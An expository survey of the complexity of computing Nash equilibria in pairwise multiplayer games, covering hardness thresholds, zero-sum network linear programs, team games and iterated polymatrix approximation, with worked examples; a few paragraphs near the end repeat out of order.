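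No such algorithm is known for pairwise games with many players. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 2014) proved that there is a constant regret below which finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if every player has two actions and at most three neighbours and the graph is bipartite. This ruled out algorithms that reach any desired accuracy in polynomial time. But the constant was unknown and extremely small, so a fast algorithm with a regret of, say, 0.001 was still possible. The work on Pure-Circuit ruled this out by starting from a problem that has no accuracy parameter for a reduction to weaken.

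Deligkas and colleagues proved that satisfying every gate of a generalized circuit is hard for errors below 0.1. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, raised this threshold to 1/6 and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for every constant error of 1/6 or more, so the threshold is now exact.

### Players that compute products

Pairwise payoffs cannot include products of two players' probabilities, but additional players can compute these products approximately. The basic device uses two players, called the helper and the output, to do linear arithmetic. Let t be the desired value, a linear expression in the inputs' probabilities. The helper's expected payoff is t if it chooses 1, and the output's probability of choosing 1 if it chooses 0. The output earns 1 for matching the helper.

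If the output's probability were below t, the helper would choose 1, and the output would then choose 1 with certainty, which is possible only if t is above 1. If the probability were above t, both would choose 0, which is possible only if t is below 0. So the output's probability equals t, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if t lies outside that range. In particular, the device can compute max(s − c, 0) for a constant c.

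Products then follow from squares, since

yz = 2((y + z)/2)² − y²/2 − z²/2,

and a chain of k straight segments approximates the square of a number s between 0 and 1:

s² ≈ s/k + (2/k) · Σ_i max(s − i/k, 0),  with i from 1 to k − 1.

This is exact at multiples of 1/k and too large by at most 1/(4k²) elsewhere. With k = 10, the computed product is within 0.005 of yz.

Computing the three products in the entry game with k = 10 requires nine truncated differences for each of the three firms, nine for each of the three pairs, and three final sums. These 57 operations use 114 players, or 117 with the firms. A firm that enters now receives 1 minus twice the computed product, which is a pairwise payoff. In any equilibrium of this larger game, each firm's regret in the original game is at most 0.01.

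In the equilibrium that corresponds to the fully mixed one, each firm enters with probability 53/75, about 0.7067, instead of 1/√2. The regret in the original game is below 0.0004, compared with about 0.09 at the corresponding point of the three-player pairwise version, which drops the three-way term.

Very small errors require too many segments, so it is better to multiply digit by digit. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2020), in *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard*, extract the first binary digit of a number by subtracting 1/2, multiplying by a large constant and capping the result at 1. This works unless the number is just above 1/2. They then subtract the digit's contribution and double the remainder to extract the next digit. The product of a digit b and a number y is max(y − (1 − b), 0), so the number of operations grows only with the number of digits.

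Finding an approximate equilibrium of a general game thus reduces to finding one in a pairwise game, though the pairwise game has many more players and the reduction loses some accuracy. Both problems are PPAD-complete. The reduction does not extend to exact equilibria, which can be irrational in general games.

### How large a regret is still hard

Hardness proofs are simplest for well-supported approximate equilibria, in which every action that a player uses with positive probability has an expected payoff within epsilon of that of the player's best action. This is stricter than an ordinary approximate equilibrium, which only limits the player's average loss and so allows a player to use a very bad action with a small probability.

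The gates in the table work for well-supported equilibria whenever ε < 1/3. When the inputs of a NOT or OR gate determine its output, the correct action has a payoff at least 1/3 higher than the wrong one, so the player cannot use the wrong one. PURIFY also copies pure bits correctly. For other inputs, its first output can be ambiguous only if p lies between (1 − 3ε)/4 and (1 + 3ε)/4, and its second only if p lies between (3 − 3ε)/4 and (3 + 3ε)/4. These intervals do not overlap if ε < 1/3. At ε = 1/3 they meet at 1/2, and the gates carry no information, because every such circuit has a well-supported approximate equilibrium in which all players choose each action with probability 1/2.

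Deligkas and colleagues proved that 1/3 is the exact threshold for pairwise games with two actions, since a polynomial-time algorithm achieves it. In this algorithm, every player starts by playing each action with probability 1/2. Whenever a player who is still mixing has an action whose payoff exceeds the other's by more than 1/3, that player switches permanently to the better action.

When the procedure stops, the actions of each player who still mixes differ in payoff by at most 1/3. When a player switches, the chosen action has an advantage above 1/3, but players who switch later may reduce it. If all these later players had switched the opposite way, the action's final advantage would still be at most 1. Because payoffs are sums over pairs, the advantage at the time of the switch is the average of this hypothetical final advantage and the actual one, so the actual one is above −1/3.

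This argument relies on the pairwise form. With three-way terms, a player's payoff against opponents who mix equally is an average over all combinations of their actions, and the payoffs at two opposite combinations no longer determine it.

The upper bound is lower for ordinary approximate equilibria. If players switch at an advantage of 2/5, their regret is at most 1/5, because those who still mix lose at most half of 2/5 and those who switched lose at most 1 − 2 · 2/5. Melissourgos presented an algorithm with this guarantee in a 2023 tutorial. In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos reduced the regret to 0.191 with a related method that starts with all values unresolved and refines them step by step.

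The hardness threshold is lower too, because players can now make small mistakes. We count probabilities up to 1/8 as 0 and those from 7/8 as 1. If the input of a PURIFY gate is 1/8, the first output player expects 7/24 from choosing 0 and 3/24 from choosing 1, a difference of 1/6. A regret of at most ε then limits the probability of the wrong action to 6ε, which is at most 1/8 when ε is at most 1/48. The other gates also work at this value, so finding an equilibrium with a regret of 1/48 is PPAD-hard. Deligkas and colleagues raised the bound to 2√73 − 17, or about 0.088.

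The table shows the best results for payoffs scaled so that each player's total lies between 0 and 1. It includes graphical games, which allow arbitrary payoffs among neighbours.

| Games | Regret: PPAD-hard | Regret: algorithm | Well-supported: PPAD-hard | Well-supported: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, two actions | below 0.088 | 0.191 | below 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pairwise, any number of actions | below 0.088 | 0.5 plus any constant | below 1/3 | 1 (trivial) |
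| Graphical, two actions | below 1/2 | 1/2 | below 1 | 1 (trivial) |

The algorithm for any number of actions is the descent method that outperformed Lemke's algorithm on most of the games in the 2016 experiments. Its guarantee comes from the same group's earlier work, and *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) still cites it. Nobody knows whether finding an approximate equilibrium is hard when the approximation error is between 0.088 and 0.5. With two actions, this range narrows to between 0.088 and 0.191.

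A specific constant helps prove that other problems are hard. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi (2026), in *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition*, study firms that choose how much to sell in several markets, where prices fall as total supply rises. They turn a pairwise game with two actions into such an economy, so that an accurate enough equilibrium of the economy gives a profile of the game with regret at most 1/20. Finding an equilibrium of the economy with a small constant regret is therefore PPAD-hard if, for example, the price is a polynomial of degree four in total supply and four firms share a market. With the same degree but three firms per market, there is a polynomial-time algorithm.

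### No such constant for general games

The guarantee of 0.5 holds for pairwise games with any number of players. For general games given by their full payoff tables, the best known polynomial-time guarantee weakens as the number of players grows. For two players, it is about 0.30954, which *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) achieves up to an arbitrarily small constant. For three players, it is 1/2 plus any positive constant. With more players, the known guarantees approach 1, which every strategy profile satisfies.

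Deng and colleagues showed that this is probably unavoidable. They assumed PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that the basic PPAD problem of finding another end of a path takes exponential time. Under this assumption, for every regret below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that regret. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude reported refutations of a similar hypothesis about the satisfiability problem, but PPAD-ETH already allows for savings in the exponent as small as the ones they report.

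The proof turns a small game into one with many players, each of whom submits a sequence of action combinations for the small game. In each round, a filter removes sequences that do badly against the rest, and a player earns 1 only if their sequence survives every round intact. Few sequences can survive, so the average payoff is low. If the submissions do not yield an approximate equilibrium of the small game, every player could switch to a sequence that almost certainly survives, and so has a regret close to 1.

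The payoffs in this construction depend on all the players jointly. If they were sums over pairs, the descent method would find a profile with regret of about one half in polynomial time. The pairwise form therefore makes computation easier when the allowed regret is a large constant, but not when it is a small one.

### Trees and paths

Cycles are essential to the circuits above, because without them one could evaluate the gates in order. Researchers therefore hoped that pairwise games on trees would be easy. Littman, Kearns and Singh published an algorithm for finding exact equilibria of two-action graphical games on trees. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg later found that it does not work and that the natural fix takes exponential time. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for two-action games on paths and cycles.

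Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani settled the question for games with more actions by showing that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard for pairwise games on trees with 20 actions per player, and even on paths with 400. Each player simulates all the gates at one level of a circuit, rather than a single gate as in earlier constructions. The circuit computes a function from the unit square to itself, and its width stays constant however long it is, so a fixed number of actions is enough. Finding an equilibrium then requires finding a fixed point of that function. Influence can run in both directions along each edge of a tree, so feedback is possible without a cycle in the graph.

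The proof depends on exact probabilities, because a single probability can carry many binary digits along the path and rounding loses them. If the number of actions is bounded, Ortiz and Irfan's algorithm finds approximate equilibria on trees in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. Finding an equilibrium with a regret of 0.001 is therefore easy on a tree but PPAD-hard on general graphs, even when every player has only three neighbours.

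### Equilibria with additional properties

The same gates show that it is NP-hard to find an approximate equilibrium with a particular property. The reduction gives each variable in a logical formula a player whose payoffs are always zero, so any probability is a best reply. Each of these players feeds into a PURIFY gate. The gate's second output serves as the literal "x is true", because it can choose 1 only if the variable's probability is at least 3/4. A NOT gate on the first output serves as "x is false", because it can choose 1 only if the probability is at most 1/4. OR and AND gates then evaluate the formula.

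The final output player can choose 1 only if every clause contains a literal whose player chooses 1 with positive probability. The players for a variable and its negation never both do this, so the literals whose players do describe a satisfying assignment. Conversely, a satisfying assignment gives an equilibrium in which the final player chooses 1. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is therefore NP-hard, and it remains NP-hard for well-supported approximate equilibria with any epsilon below 1/3.

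Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani proved stronger results in 2017. They showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a pairwise game has an approximate equilibrium that meets a requirement such as a minimum total payoff. This holds for nine natural requirements and for every regret below 1. For two-player games, the comparable results give only quasi-polynomial lower bounds.

Correlated equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed in 2008 how to compute one in time polynomial in the short description of a pairwise game. But an additional requirement can make them just as hard to find. Anagnostides and Zheng (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria*, consider correlated equilibria in which each player could do just as well by ignoring the mediator and choosing one fixed action. Their motivation was pricing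 algorithms, which regulators may want to stop from profiting from information about competitors. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in pairwise games with at most three neighbours per player, even when a constant error is allowed. In the games that the proof constructs, the condition makes the players' choices almost independent, so the correlated equilibrium gives an approximate Nash equilibrium.

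### Leaving some players dissatisfied

Satisfying most players and ignoring the rest is a weaker goal than finding an approximate equilibrium. In the four-player cycle, for example, we can let u, v, w and x all choose 0, which satisfies every player except u. In larger circuits, ignoring a few gates might break all the cycles, so that we can evaluate the remaining gates in order.

In 2016 Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that this does not make the problem easy in general. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the conjecture, known as PCP-for-PPAD, as follows: for some positive constants τ and γ, it is PPAD-hard to find values for a generalized circuit that satisfy all but a fraction γ of its gates up to an error of τ, even if each node is an input at most twice. The name refers to the PCP theorem, which implies that for some NP-complete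 problems it is NP-hard even to satisfy nearly all of the constraints.

For pairwise games, the conjecture implies that there are constants ε and η for which it is PPAD-hard to find a profile where at most a fraction η of the players have regret above ε. Deng and colleagues recall that this holds even for games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player. Rubinstein's theorem covers only profiles in which no player's regret exceeds ε.

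The original conjecture also asks for a quasilinear reduction, meaning that the circuit can be larger than the original PPAD problem only by logarithmic factors. For the case in which every gate must hold, *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) describes a chain of such reductions from the problem of finding the end of a path to pairwise games with two actions. Because these reductions increase the size so little, an exponential lower bound for the path problem implies a lower bound for the games that is nearly exponential in the number of players. A reduction that squared the size would give a much weaker bound.

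On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasilinear version of the conjecture, in a manuscript generated with one of its models. Other papers from that month cite the manuscript but do not yet build on it. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), about a way of allocating goods without money, still explicitly assumes the conjecture. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) had used the same assumption to show that, in certain markets, finding prices at which every buyer gets a nearly optimal bundle is PPAD-hard.

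However, the fraction of dissatisfied players cannot be large. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos consider pairwise games with a fixed number of actions in which each player's payoff depends on at most two others, as in the circuits above. Their algorithm sets aside at most about a quarter of the players, chosen so that the rest fall into small groups with no cycles between groups. It then solves the groups one after another by exhaustive search. This takes polynomial time and gives a profile in which nearly three quarters of the players or more have zero regret.

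For generalized circuits, a similar method satisfies all but slightly more than 1/5 of the gates. In Pure-Circuit with each node used as an input once, the unsatisfied fraction is 1/8, because there are as many PURIFY gates as two-input gates, so the latter make up at most half of all gates. Unless every problem in PPAD is easy, the constants in the conjecture must lie below these limits. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos list proving hardness for any specific fraction as a major open problem.

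## Networks of zero-sum games solved by linear programming

In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the payoffs of all players add up to zero for every combination of actions. An output player therefore cannot gain without the others losing, as the gates of a simulated circuit require. A single linear program finds an exact equilibrium of such a game, for any number of players and any graph.

### The linear program

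The unknowns are the players' probabilities and one number w_i for each player:

minimise Σ_i w_i
subject to w_i ≥ u_i(s, x) for every player i and every action s of that player,

where all probabilities are nonnegative and each player's add up to 1. For a given profile x, the smallest possible w_i is the payoff of player i's best reply. The constraints are linear because the game is pairwise.

A best reply gives a player at least the payoff of their current strategy, so w_i ≥ u_i(x). Adding these inequalities over all players gives Σ_i w_i ≥ Σ_i u_i(x) = 0, so the objective is never below zero. At an equilibrium every player receives the best-reply payoff, so the objective can be zero there, and Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Conversely, if the objective is zero, the differences w_i − u_i(x) add up to zero, and since none is negative, all are zero and no player can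 gain by changing strategy. The optimal solutions are therefore exactly the equilibria. Cai and Daskalakis, in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, credit this form of the program to Ozan Candogan.

When each w_i is as small as the constraints allow, the objective equals the sum of all players' regrets. A solution with an objective of 0.01 is therefore an approximate equilibrium in which no regret exceeds 0.01. The minimum total regret is zero in every finite game, but finding it is usually not a linear problem, because total regret is Σ_i w_i − Σ_i u_i(x) and the second sum contains products of probabilities. The zero-sum condition makes that sum zero, which leaves a linear objective, and the pairwise form keeps products of probabilities out of the constraints.

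*Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) also applies the proof to games that move between states over time. The program's minimum is again zero, but the program is nonlinear, so knowing this value does not by itself give a fast algorithm.

### A triangle with numbers

Star networks have a simpler program. The player in the middle can assume that each opponent will separately do as much damage as possible, and choose the strategy with the best guaranteed total. This reasoning fails when the opponents also play each other, as Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem*, illustrate with a triangle. We can give their example the following numbers:

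- Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies for a stake of 2, and player 1 wins if the coins match.
- Players 1 and 3 do the same for a stake of 1, and player 1 again wins if the coins match.
- Player 3 pays player 2 an amount of 10 whenever player 2 chooses heads.

Let p, q and r be the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 choose heads. The program minimises w_1 + w_2 + w_3 subject to

w_1 ≥ 4q + 2r − 3,  w_1 ≥ 3 − 4q − 2r,
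w_2 ≥ 12 − 4p,  w_2 ≥ 4p − 2,
w_3 ≥ 1 − 2p − 10q,  w_3 ≥ 2p − 1 − 10q.

In each line, the first bound is the payoff from heads and the second is the payoff from tails. If everyone tosses a fair coin, the best-reply payoffs are 0, 10 and −5. Their sum is 5, which is the regret of player 2, who receives 5 but could get 10.

To find the minimum, we add the first bound on w_1, the first on w_2 and the second on w_3:

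w_1 + w_2 + w_3 ≥ 8 − 2p − 6q + 2r.

When p, q and r are probabilities, the right side is never negative, and it is zero only if p = q = 1 and r = 0. At that point the best-reply payoffs are 1, 8 and −9, which add up to zero. So in the only equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails.

Player 1 earns 1 in total from two games that are each fair. Player 2 would like to avoid matching player 1, but would then give up the 10 from player 3. Under the linear program for star networks, player 1 would toss a fair coin, which guarantees exactly 0. The equilibrium strategy is riskier, because player 1 would lose 3 if both opponents chose tails. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy always maximises the payoff that a player can guarantee, but in networks it need not.

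If player 3 pays only 2 for heads, player 2 can no longer ignore player 1. The solution is then p = q = 3/4 and r = 0, with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1. Player 2 is indifferent because heads and tails both earn 1 on average. Heads wins 2 from player 3 and loses an average of 1 to player 1, while tails wins an average of 1 from player 1.

### From Bregman and Fokin to one small program

L. M. Bregman and I. N. Fokin studied these games in papers from 1987 and 1998. They also used linear programming, but their programs had exponentially many variables and constraints. They solved these programs with column generation, a version of the simplex method that adds variables only as needed, and this did not give a polynomial-time algorithm.

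In 2009 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, unaware of the earlier work, found a much shorter proof for networks in which every pair plays a zero-sum game. They replace the network with a game between two representatives, each of whom names one of the n players and an action for that player. If the representatives name two neighbours, each receives what their named player would receive from the other. As in the hardness proof for two-player games, a side game makes the representatives name all players almost equally often. Here the side game is a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors with one sign per player.

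The result is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. Each network player's strategy is given by how often a representative chooses each action when naming that player. These strategies form an approximate equilibrium, and a final linear program, restricted to the actions in use, makes it exact. Ilan Adler pointed out that the side game is unnecessary, since linear constraints can force the representatives to name every player equally often.

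Cai and Daskalakis extended the method in 2011 to pairwise games in which the payoffs of all players together must add up to zero or another constant, but those of each pair need not. In a small version of their Wild West example, a miner sends gold worth 1 through either a northern or a southern pass. A different gang controls each pass and can watch only one of its two paths. The miner's payoff is the gold that arrives and a gang's payoff is the gold it steals, so the total is always 1. But the game between the miner and the northern gang is not constant-sum, because their payoffs from it add up to 1 if the gold goes north and 0 if it goes south.

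The difference is only in how the miner's payoff is split between the two games. Whenever the wagon goes south, we can add 1 to the miner's payoff in the game with the northern gang and subtract 1 in the game with the southern gang. The miner's total stays the same, and each pair's payoffs now have a constant sum, 1 in the northern game and 0 in the southern game.

Cai and Daskalakis proved that every pairwise game with a constant total has such a rearrangement, which a computer can find in polynomial time. To see why, suppose two neighbours both change their actions. Every other game involves at most one of them, so the effects of their changes on the total payoff from those games add up. Since the grand total cannot change, the two neighbours' joint payoff from the game between them must also be a sum of two parts, one for each neighbour's action. Each player can then move their own part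 from one game to another. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2016) brought this line of work together.

### What carries over from two players

*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game form a convex set and all give a player the same expected payoff. In a convex set of equilibria, any weighted average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. The equilibria of a zero-sum network also form a convex set, because the optimal solutions of a linear program always do. This is not true of the three-player coordination game, where everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both equilibria, but everyone choosing each action with probability 1/2 is not.

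Simple learning rules also find equilibria in zero-sum networks. Suppose that, over T rounds, no player could have increased their total payoff by more than g(T) by using one fixed strategy throughout. If g(T) grows more slowly than T, game theorists call the players' behaviour no-regret. Many algorithms achieve this, including multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on how well the action would have done in the last round.

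Let x̄ be the profile in which each player uses the average of their strategies over all rounds. In a pairwise game, the payoff of an action against x̄ equals its average payoff over the rounds, so it exceeds the player's own average payoff by at most g(T)/T. The average payoffs of all n players sum to zero, so their best-reply payoffs against x̄ add up to at most n · g(T)/T. This sum is the objective of the linear program, so no player's regret at x̄ exceeds n · g(T)/T. With multiplicative weights, g(T) grows like the square root of T, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. The bound applies only to the average strategies, and the strategies in individual rounds need not converge.

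A player's payoff, however, can differ between equilibria. Suppose player 2 must pay 1 to either player 1 or player 3, who have no choices. Player 2's game with each of them is zero-sum, and player 2 always loses 1, so every strategy of player 2 gives an equilibrium. Player 1's payoff can be anything from 0 to 1. Cai and Daskalakis note that such examples depend on coincidences among the payoffs, and that a slight perturbation makes each player's equilibrium payoff unique.

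Combining players' strategies from different equilibria also does not always give another equilibrium, as it does in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose player 2 plays matching pennies with players 1 and 3, trying to match player 1 and to avoid matching player 3. In every equilibrium, player 2 tosses a fair coin, and players 1 and 3 choose heads with the same probability, which can take any value. Players 1 and 3 therefore both choose heads in one equilibrium and both choose tails in another. But if player 1 takes tails from one and player 3 takes heads from the other, player 2 can win both games by choosing tails instead of tossing a coin.

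### Why the payoffs must be both pairwise and zero-sum

Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player with only one action, whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. This doesn't change the first two players' incentives, so the equilibria stay the same. Since finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for two-player games, it is also PPAD-hard for three-player zero-sum games.

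The balancing player's payoff is generally not a sum over pairs. If two players play the coordination game from earlier, the balancing player gets −4 when both choose A, −2 when both choose B, and 0 when their choices differ. These payoffs fail the same test as the entry game, because −4 and −2 do not add up to 0. In the linear program, the constraint on the balancing player's best-reply payoff would contain products of the other two players' probabilities.

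The linear programming method also fails if the games stay pairwise but the zero-sum condition is relaxed. In a strictly competitive game, any change in the two players' mixed strategies that makes one player better off makes the other worse off. Such a game is a zero-sum game in which each player's payoffs have been multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. With only two players, this rescaling does not affect the equilibria. In a network, however, players add up payoffs from several games, and the relative scale of the two players' payoffs may differ from one pair to the next.

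Cai and Daskalakis proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for networks of strictly competitive games. Their proof uses the fact that two such games can add up to a coordination game, in which both players always receive the same payoff. If a combination of actions pays the players 2a and −a in the first game, and −a and 2a in the second, each gets a in total. Any two-player game is the sum of a coordination game and a zero-sum game. For example, payoffs of 3 and 1 split into a coordination payoff of 2 for each player and zero-sum payoffs of 1 and −1.

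This construction needs two games between the same two players, but a network allows only one. Cai and Daskalakis therefore give every player a twin and add a third player who plays zero-sum games with both. The third player gains from any difference between the twins' strategies, and the twins' resulting losses push them back towards the same strategy. Each player can then play a coordination game with one of a neighbouring pair of twins and a zero-sum game with the other, which has the same effect as playing both games with a single neighbour.

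Networks with only coordination games always have a pure equilibrium, because whenever one player switches to a better action, the payoffs summed over all players also rise, so the switching must end. But it may take exponentially many switches. Finding a pure equilibrium is complete for PLS, the class of problems that ask for a solution that no small change can improve. Finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is in both PLS and PPAD, and Cai and Daskalakis left open whether it takes polynomial time. They compared it with simple stochastic games, which were also in both classes and had no known polynomial-time algorithm then. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (November 2026) listed a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among OpenAI's new results.

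### Two teams

The construction with twins divides the players into three groups, with coordination games within each group and zero-sum games between groups. The problem is therefore PPAD-complete for three teams. The two-team case seemed more likely to be tractable, since zero-sum games are easy to solve with two players and hard with three.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) notes that if neither team has internal games, every pair plays a zero-sum game and the linear program applies. It also applies if one team can coordinate perfectly and its opponents do not play each other, because that team then acts as the single player at the centre of a star. But if teammates choose independently, the payoffs from their internal games do not cancel. With teams of equal size, giving every player the whole team's result would make all payoffs cancel, but they would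 no longer be pairwise because each player's payoff would include games between other players.

Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* that the two-team problem is CLS-hard when the allowed regret is exponentially small. CLS is the intersection of PPAD and PLS, and it contains the search problems whose solutions are guaranteed by both a fixed-point argument and a local search argument. The problem is CLS-hard even if only one team has internal games, and in that case it is CLS-complete. The paper left open whether the problem is as hard as pairwise games in general when both teams have internal games.

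In June 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding an approximate equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete, even if the allowed regret shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. The same month, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues independently proved PPAD-hardness in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, both for two players per team with many actions each and for many players with two actions each.

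| Internal games | Exponentially small regret | Polynomially small regret |
|---|---|---|
| In neither team | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| In one team | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| In both teams | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

The polynomial-time entry for one team with internal games follows from an algorithm in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026). In each round, the adversaries choose best replies and each team member takes a small gradient step. The algorithm then uses a linear program to search for adversary strategies that complete an approximate equilibrium. The number of rounds needed to bring every regret down to ε is at most a polynomial divided by ε⁴.

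Both hardness proofs from June 2026 treat the game as a min-max problem, in which one team tries to lower a common objective and the other tries to raise it. They encode Pure-Circuit, together with a second PPAD-hard problem, in an objective that contains products of three unknowns, then replace these products with quadratic terms that use additional variables. This replacement does not preserve exact solutions in general, just as the extra players that compute products in a pairwise game do not, but approximate solutions are enough for the proofs.

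### The linear programming result of November 2026

The linear program for a zero-sum network is small. With ten players and five actions each, it has 60 unknowns, 50 best-reply constraints and 10 equations, plus the condition that probabilities are nonnegative. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method had long solved linear programs in polynomial time, but only in the weak sense that Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the input, so giving the same network's payoffs to more digits could require more steps as well as longer calculations in each step.

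On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes this dependence. An exact equilibrium of a zero-sum polymatrix game can therefore be found in a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the numbers of players and actions, however many digits the payoffs have. Two-team games, strictly competitive networks and general pairwise games remain as hard as before, because their equilibrium problems do not reduce to a linear program.

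The same release disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the paths that the simplex method follows. The textbook version of the method walks from corner to corner along the edges of the set of feasible solutions. For some linear programs, even the shortest such walk is now known to exceed any polynomial bound, so the textbook method cannot always be fast. Huiberts expects little practical effect, since the smallest counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and practical simplex programs slightly perturb the constraints or costs.

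The probabilities are the fractions 3/4, 17/24 and 577/816. Each local game has a rational solution, and only the sequence approaches the irrational one.

Pivoting solves a single pairwise approximation exactly, but the solution still has a regret of 0.094 because the approximation omits the three-way term. Approximating again at the new profile corrects most of this error. Three rounds with three players leave less regret than the single pairwise game with 114 additional players, which left just under 0.0004.

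However, this sequence assumes the solver always returns the fully mixed equilibrium. The local game at p = 1/2 has seven equilibria, six of which are also equilibria of the original game. If Howson's method starts with all firms entering, it finds the one in which the first firm stays out. The procedure then stops after one round, at an exact equilibrium far from 1/√2.

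## Solving a multi-player game through a sequence of pairwise ones

Linear programming and pivoting both rely on payoffs that are sums over pairs. For games without this property, Govindan and Wilson (2004), in *Computing Nash equilibria by iterated polymatrix approximation*, proposed solving a sequence of pairwise games. The method starts from any strategy profile and repeats three steps:

1. Build a pairwise game that matches the original game's payoffs to first order at the current profile.
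2. Find an equilibrium of this local game by pivoting.
3. Move to that equilibrium, or part of the way towards it.

It stops when the profile no longer changes.

### The local pairwise game

If two opponents' probabilities y and z are close to p and q, then

yz ≈ qy + pz − pq,

with an error of exactly (y − p)(z − q). The right side contains no product of y and z, so replacing every product in this way leaves payoffs that are sums over opponents.

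To write the result as payoff matrices, let u_i(s, t; x) be player i's expected payoff when i plays s, player j plays t and everyone else follows the current profile x. With n players, the local payoffs are

A_ij(s, t) = u_i(s, t; x) − (n − 2)/(n − 1) · u_i(s, x).

If everyone plays x, summing the first term over the n − 1 opponents counts the payoff u_i(s, x) a total of n − 1 times, and the second term removes the n − 2 extra copies. Each action's expected payoff at x is therefore the same in both games, so x is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the local game at x. If the method stops changing x, it has found an equilibrium of the original game.

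The local game is small, but building it can take a lot of computation. With ten players and five actions each, it has 2,250 payoffs, and each is an average over the other eight players' 5^8 = 390,625 action combinations.

### Newton's method in the entry game

Suppose all three firms in the entry game currently enter with probability p. Replacing yz by py + pz − p² changes the payoff from entering from 1 − 2yz to

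1 + 2p² − 2p(y + z).

At p = 1/2 this is 1.5 − y − z, which is the pairwise entry game that Howson's method solved earlier. If all firms mix in the local game, they enter with the same probability q, and 4pq = 1 + 2p². Therefore

q = (p + 1/(2p))/2.

This is Newton's method for solving 2p² = 1. Each step replaces the curve with its tangent and moves to the point where the tangent crosses zero. Starting from p = 1/2, the method gives the following values, with regrets measured in the original game.

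| Step | Probability of entering | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.70833 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.70711 | 0.000002 |

After a step from p, the distance to the exact solution 1/√2 is (p − 1/√2)²/(2p), so each step roughly squares the error. The probabilities are 3/4, 17/24 and 577/816. Each local game has a rational solution, so the sequence approaches the irrational solution without reaching it.

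Pivoting solves a single pairwise approximation exactly, but the solution still has a regret of 0.094 in the original game because the approximation omits the three-way term. Approximating again at the new profile corrects most of this error. Three rounds with three players give a smaller regret than the single pairwise game with 114 additional players, which had a regret of just under 0.0004.

However, this sequence assumes the solver always returns the fully mixed equilibrium. Six of the seven equilibria of the local game at p = 1/2 are also equilibria of the original game, and Howson's method can end at one of these six. If it does, the procedure stops after one round, at an exact equilibrium far from the fully mixed one.

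### How far to move

*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) describes the method with simpler matrices that contain only u_i(s, t; x). At x, this multiplies all payoffs by n − 1, which doesn't affect best replies, but away from x the local game may have different equilibria. In the entry game, a firm now expects 2 − 2p(y + z) from entering, and in the fully mixed solution each firm enters with probability 1/(2p). If the firms started at 0.5 and moved all the way to this solution at each step, they would alternate between 0.5 and 1 forever.

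Moving halfway gives the Newton step. More generally, if all players use all their actions, the Newton step covers 1/(n − 1) of the distance to the solution of the simpler local game. Govindan and Wilson's procedure instead uses the last two rounds to estimate how the solution changes with the profile, and adjusts its moves based on that estimate.

Moving less in each round is more cautious but slower. QuantEcon's *GameTracer.jl* uses 2% of the full update by default. If the firms moved 2% of the way to 1/(2p) in each round, the error would shrink by about 4% per round near the solution, so each additional correct digit would take about 56 rounds.

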